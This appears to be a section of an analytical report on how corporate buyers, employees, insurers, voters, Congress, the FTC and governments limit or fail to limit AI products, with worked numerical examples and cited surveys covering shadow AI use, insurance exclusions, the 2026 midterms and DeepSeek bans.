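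OpenAI's record is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Three months after announcing the new measures, OpenAI still listed monitoring and isolated test environments among its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. To tell whether the response has lasted, an outsider would need to know how many people now do the team's work, whether they can still delay a release, and how much computing power the monitoring still gets.

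## Corporate buyers, insurers, governments and voters

A hospital that buys a chatbot can test it for months, demand contract changes and refuse to pay, while a patient can do little except stop using it. Insurers can make a risky product more expensive to run, and governments can forbid it. If these institutions distrust an AI system, or answer to people who do, they could therefore limit it even when consumers can't judge it or when it mostly harms people who don't use it.

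### Companies that refuse AI

Companies abandon many AI projects, but only partly out of distrust. In 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe, and 42% had dropped most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The main obstacles they named were cost, data privacy and security. The 42% figure isn't a reliable measure of distrust, because a project can fail on cost even when nobody doubts its safety.

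Bans on particular tools are clearer evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot. Wired reported in February 2026 that Meta and several smaller technology companies had restricted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take control of a user's computer, because of security fears.

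Microsoft distinguished between DeepSeek's app and its model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app, partly because their data might end up in China. But Microsoft was selling access to a DeepSeek model on its own servers, which Smith said it had modified to remove harmful behavior. Few consumers could separate the risks of an app from those of the model behind it, let alone fix the model.

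Complete bans on chatbots at work are now rare. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. About 6% said their employer banned chatbots, while 43% said their employer encouraged using them. The remaining bans were mostly in work that involves sensitive data or requires great accuracy, such as financial advice and law. Many employers had been stricter when ChatGPT first appeared, so corporate distrust seems to have faded as the tools became more useful and companies bought versions they could control.

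A powerful buyer may also want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI.

### Employees who use it anyway

When a company refuses AI, its employees can still open a chatbot on their phones. The Melbourne and KPMG survey described earlier found that 44% of employees who responded had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones among those who used AI at work. But the 44% can include people who broke the rules while using an approved chatbot, for example by pasting in a client's name, so it doesn't measure how many used a forbidden one.

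Security companies publish more alarming figures. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers surveyed by the software company PagerDuty admitted using banned AI tools. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking such tools, has data on what its customers' employees did between October 2024 and October 2025. In that data, according to SecurityBrief UK, nine in ten organizations blocked at least one generative AI tool, and 47% of the people using such tools did so at least partly through personal accounts.

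Netskope gains from making the problem look large. Network records have an advantage over surveys, because employees may not admit to breaking a rule, but the records miss anyone who uses a personal laptop at home. The trend in personal account use is less alarming than the level, since IT Pro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* notes that reliance on personal accounts had declined. Using a personal account is also not always forbidden.

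Interviews partly explain why people take the risk. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), blind and low-vision software professionals describe relying on AI to keep up with their colleagues. Three used it on personal laptops to avoid being caught, and a more senior participant had "turned a blind eye" when colleagues seemed to be using it responsibly. People who depend on a tool this much will be among the last to obey a ban. But bans deter others. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research that found employer restrictions were a leading barrier for workers who had not adopted AI.

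The Danish figures give a rough estimate of when a company leaks more data by not providing AI than by providing it. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied their own version and trained staff, 93% had. If workers in the first group use personal accounts and those in the second use company accounts, the company that does nothing leaks more data when a personal account is more than 2.3 times as likely to leak it (93 divided by 41). For daily users alone, who made up 7% and 28% of workers, the threshold is 4. Most employers in the first group had taken no position on chatbots, so this is not an estimate of what happens under a ban.

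A company could check whether its ban on a chatbot works by surveying staff anonymously, before the ban and a few months after, about which tools they used for particular tasks. A fall in chatbot traffic on the office network shows only that people used it less there.

### How insurance could make risk expensive

Insurers have a direct financial interest in how dangerous a product is. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool 100,000 times a year, and one use in 1,000 leads to a serious error. If 2% of those errors result in a claim and the average claim costs $200,000, the insurer expects to pay $400,000 a year. If a fifth of the premium goes to expenses and profit, it charges $500,000. It charges $1 million for a tool twice as hazardous, so the hospital saves $500,000 a year by choosing the safer tool.

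The saving disappears if the insurer can't tell the two tools apart. It might then charge $750,000 for either, and the hospital would have no reason to prefer the safer one. Insurers also care only about harm that someone can claim for. In the example, 98% of the errors cost the insurer nothing, perhaps because the patients never learn what went wrong.

Insurers can also attach conditions, such as requiring a doctor to review every diagnosis. This changes how the hospital uses the tool even if the tool stays the same. Alternatively, insurers can exclude AI from the policy, which leaves the hospital to pay for its own losses. A hospital with a lot to lose might then give up the tool, while a start-up with $100,000 in the bank might carry on because it can't lose more than it has. Exclusions may therefore drive the more responsible companies away from AI first.

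### What insurers have done

American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

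Insurers are especially worried about many customers having losses at the same time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in one AI model that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers normally pay the few customers who have losses with premiums from the many who don't, which doesn't work if every customer uses the same faulty model.

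Other insurers see a new market. Since 2025 the company Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI product performs worse than expected. The start-up AIUC tests AI agents against its own safety standard before arranging insurance for them. These policies fit the theory best, because a company must provide some evidence of its product's safety to get one. But companies apply voluntarily, and those with the most dangerous products have the least reason to apply.

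There seems to be no public case so far of an insurer stopping a major AI deployment. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, far less than it might owe if it lost several large lawsuits, and that it was considering setting aside investors' money for claims. OpenAI still kept releasing products. Insurance prices don't seem to be putting much pressure on ordinary businesses either. *Australia and New Zealand AI adoption outpaces governance* (Libatique, 2026) reports that cyber insurance in the region was getting cheaper while exposure to AI risks was changing. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing companies that received an AI exclusion when they renewed their policies in 2026 with similar companies that didn't, to see whether the first group cut back on AI.

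### Leaving and protesting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between two responses to an organization in decline. People can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it by complaining, campaigning or voting (voice). The two can work against each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they were losing customers to trucks. The state covered the railways' losses, so the departures put little pressure on managers, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained most loudly.

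An AI company with patient investors could be in the same position as the railways. If the users who care most about safety leave for a rival, those who remain may be easier to please.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models a competitive market in which companies can pay to avoid harming outsiders and some people care at least slightly about others. In this model, shareholder votes generally do more than boycotts or share sales to make companies behave responsibly.

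Suppose, for example, that a company could prevent $50 million in harm to strangers by spending $10 million on a safeguard. If it has a million shareholders with equal stakes, the safeguard costs each of them $10. A shareholder who imagines that her vote will decide the matter compares her $10 with a net gain of about $40 million for everyone else. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only a millionth of her own, that gain is worth about $40 to her, so she will vote for the safeguard.

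Now suppose the company also has a million customers, and each customer's use causes $50 of the harm. A customer who would lose $10 worth of enjoyment by giving up the product would prevent at most $50 of harm, so she will boycott it only if she values a stranger's dollar at 20 cents or more. If the company then cuts its price and other people take up 39% of the use she gave up, as in the earlier example using pork elasticities, she prevents only $30.50 of harm and the threshold rises to 33 cents. She gives up as much as the shareholder does, but she changes only her own use, while the shareholder changes the whole company's conduct.

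The result depends on shareholders being able to vote on the safeguard, and on most of them having small stakes and caring a little about strangers. These conditions don't fit the AI industry very well. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders' wishes hardly matter there. Also, a company can't respond to a boycott by cutting the price of a chatbot that is already free, which removes one of the disadvantages of a boycott.

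Like the shareholders, voters can support a rule that binds people who would never have joined a boycott, while each voter bears only a small part of the burden. But in an election, voters have to weigh AI alongside inflation, war and everything else on their minds.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an analysis for the news site Transformer, argues that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since candidates may talk a lot about an issue that changes few votes.

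Polls seem to disagree even more sharply. In a survey by the Republican pollster Cygnal, only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). This is probably because Cygnal's figure counts only people who put AI ahead of every other issue, while voters could tell NBC that several issues were major factors. The NBC figure also combines AI with data centers, which some people oppose because of noise or electricity bills.

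Voters had the most immediate effect on data centers. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Opposition to data centers was also part of Democrats' successful campaigns for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The next day, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity, Hashim reports.

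Much of that capacity could move. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes journalist Casey Newton's point that AI companies can build in other states or countries. If companies moved four-fifths of the affected capacity, the planned expansion would shrink by only 9%. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expected heavy spending on AI in 2027.

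A national law, unlike a local ban on data centers, could treat careful and careless companies differently. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that sets safety standards and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would have to sign it, because overriding a veto takes 67 senators and Democrats won about 55 seats. Trump has also resisted state regulation. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes his December 2025 order telling officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them.

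Congress can put pressure on companies without passing a law. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have said they will pursue. The law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. This is sensible legal advice, but if companies respond by promising less, outsiders will have fewer commitments to hold them to.

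### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, raises a similar problem. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and lead it to change how it designs its models.

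The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, including false claims about safeguards, which customers could rarely detect themselves. If the agency pursued only deception, companies would have a reason to say less about safety, because a company that makes no safety claims can't be penalized for false ones. The FTC's power over unfair practices partly solves this problem, because a product can be unfair to consumers even if its maker promised nothing.

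Subpoenas do not limit what a company can sell. To judge whether this investigation reduces harm, we would need to see whether it leads to a product change that independent testers can confirm.

### Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and governments reacted within days. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Australia, Taiwan and several US states banned the chatbot from government systems. Many South Korean ministries blocked it in early February, and on February 15 the company suspended new downloads in the country while it dealt with privacy regulators' concerns. Downloads resumed in April.

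Bans could easily get too much credit for the drop in DeepSeek use in South Korea. Mobile Index, an analytics service, estimated that the app had about 190,000 daily users there on January 28 and about 75,000 a week later. Most of the ministries' blocks came just after that drop, and the suspension of downloads came more than a week after it. People who had tried the app out of curiosity were probably losing interest, and some may have read about the privacy concerns. The suspension also let existing users keep the app, so it would have mainly affected people who hadn't yet installed it.

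Bans on government devices cover even fewer people. An Australian civil servant can't use DeepSeek on her work laptop but can use it on her own phone. The ban was meant to protect official documents, and it does if she keeps them off her phone, but it does little for her own data. Many of the bans in the United States covered only government devices, and in June 2026 about a tenth of the AI users there in Zou's survey had used DeepSeek in the past month.

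A better estimate would compare daily use of DeepSeek in a country that blocked new downloads of its app with daily use in similar countries that didn't. New installations should fall sharply only in the country with the block. Researchers would also have to count visits to DeepSeek's website and use of its models through other companies, since an app ban leaves both available.

### Rules that cover the whole market

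If a rule applies to every provider, customers who leave one company can't switch to an exempt rival in the same market. In the running example, A causes one incident per 1,000 uses and B causes two. Before the scandal, A's million uses and B's 800,000 cause 2,600 incidents in total. If a regulator makes both companies meet A's standard, the total falls to 1,800. If 100,000 uses then leave A, with 80,000 going to B and the rest to a harmless alternative, the total falls by another 20. Without the rule, the same movement would have added 60 incidents.

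Now suppose some people dislike the new safeguards and switch to a foreign website that causes five incidents per 1,000 uses. Every 1,000 uses that move add four incidents. The rule has prevented 800 incidents, so it still reduces harm overall if fewer than 200,000 uses, about 11% of the total, move. A regulator therefore doesn't need to stop everybody from getting around the rule. But if the foreign website caused 21 incidents per 1,000 uses, the limit would fall to 40,000 uses.

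These figures count harm equally wherever it happens. If someone uses the foreign website to create sexual images of people without their consent, the website's being hosted abroad does not make those people any safer.

### When rules burden the companies that obey them

Opponents of AI regulation argue that public anger produces bad rules. According to Gage, Leading the Future, a campaign network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, believes regulation entrenches large companies and helps China. A related argument is that politicians respond to what worries the public, which may not be what is most dangerous. Companies of any size that take the resulting rules seriously then pay for lawyers and lose annoyed customers to careless companies that ignore the rules.

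Age checks on pornography sites provide a test. Since 2023, more than twenty US states have required such sites to verify that visitors are adults. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in states with these laws to a weighted mix of states without them. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%. Searches for XVideos, the largest that didn't, rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks rose by 24%.

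This is close to what the critics predict, and AI companies that add age limits could face the same problem. But the two percentages are measured from different starting totals. If Pornhub had started with twice as many searches as XVideos, it would have lost 51 searches for every 24 that XVideos gained. Ignoring people who used a private network to reach Pornhub, harm would then rise only if XVideos were more than about 2.1 times as hazardous as Pornhub. If the sites had started out equal, XVideos would have gained almost as much as Pornhub lost, and the laws would mostly have moved people from one site to the other. Search counts also don't measure visits or show how many of the people searching were children.

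A company can also comply with a law without being careful. Pornhub complied in most of these states by blocking all visitors, which is little evidence of how well it handles illegal material. The laws applied to XVideos too, but states had trouble enforcing them against a site run from the Czech Republic, so the laws burdened Pornhub more.

Regulators have more ways to restrict a popular AI app than a modified open-weight model on someone's own computer. Apple and Google can remove the app from their stores, and payment companies can refuse to process its subscriptions, but people can use the model without either. A regulator drafting an age limit for companion chatbots could therefore start by listing the services teenagers would use instead and checking which of them it could force to comply.
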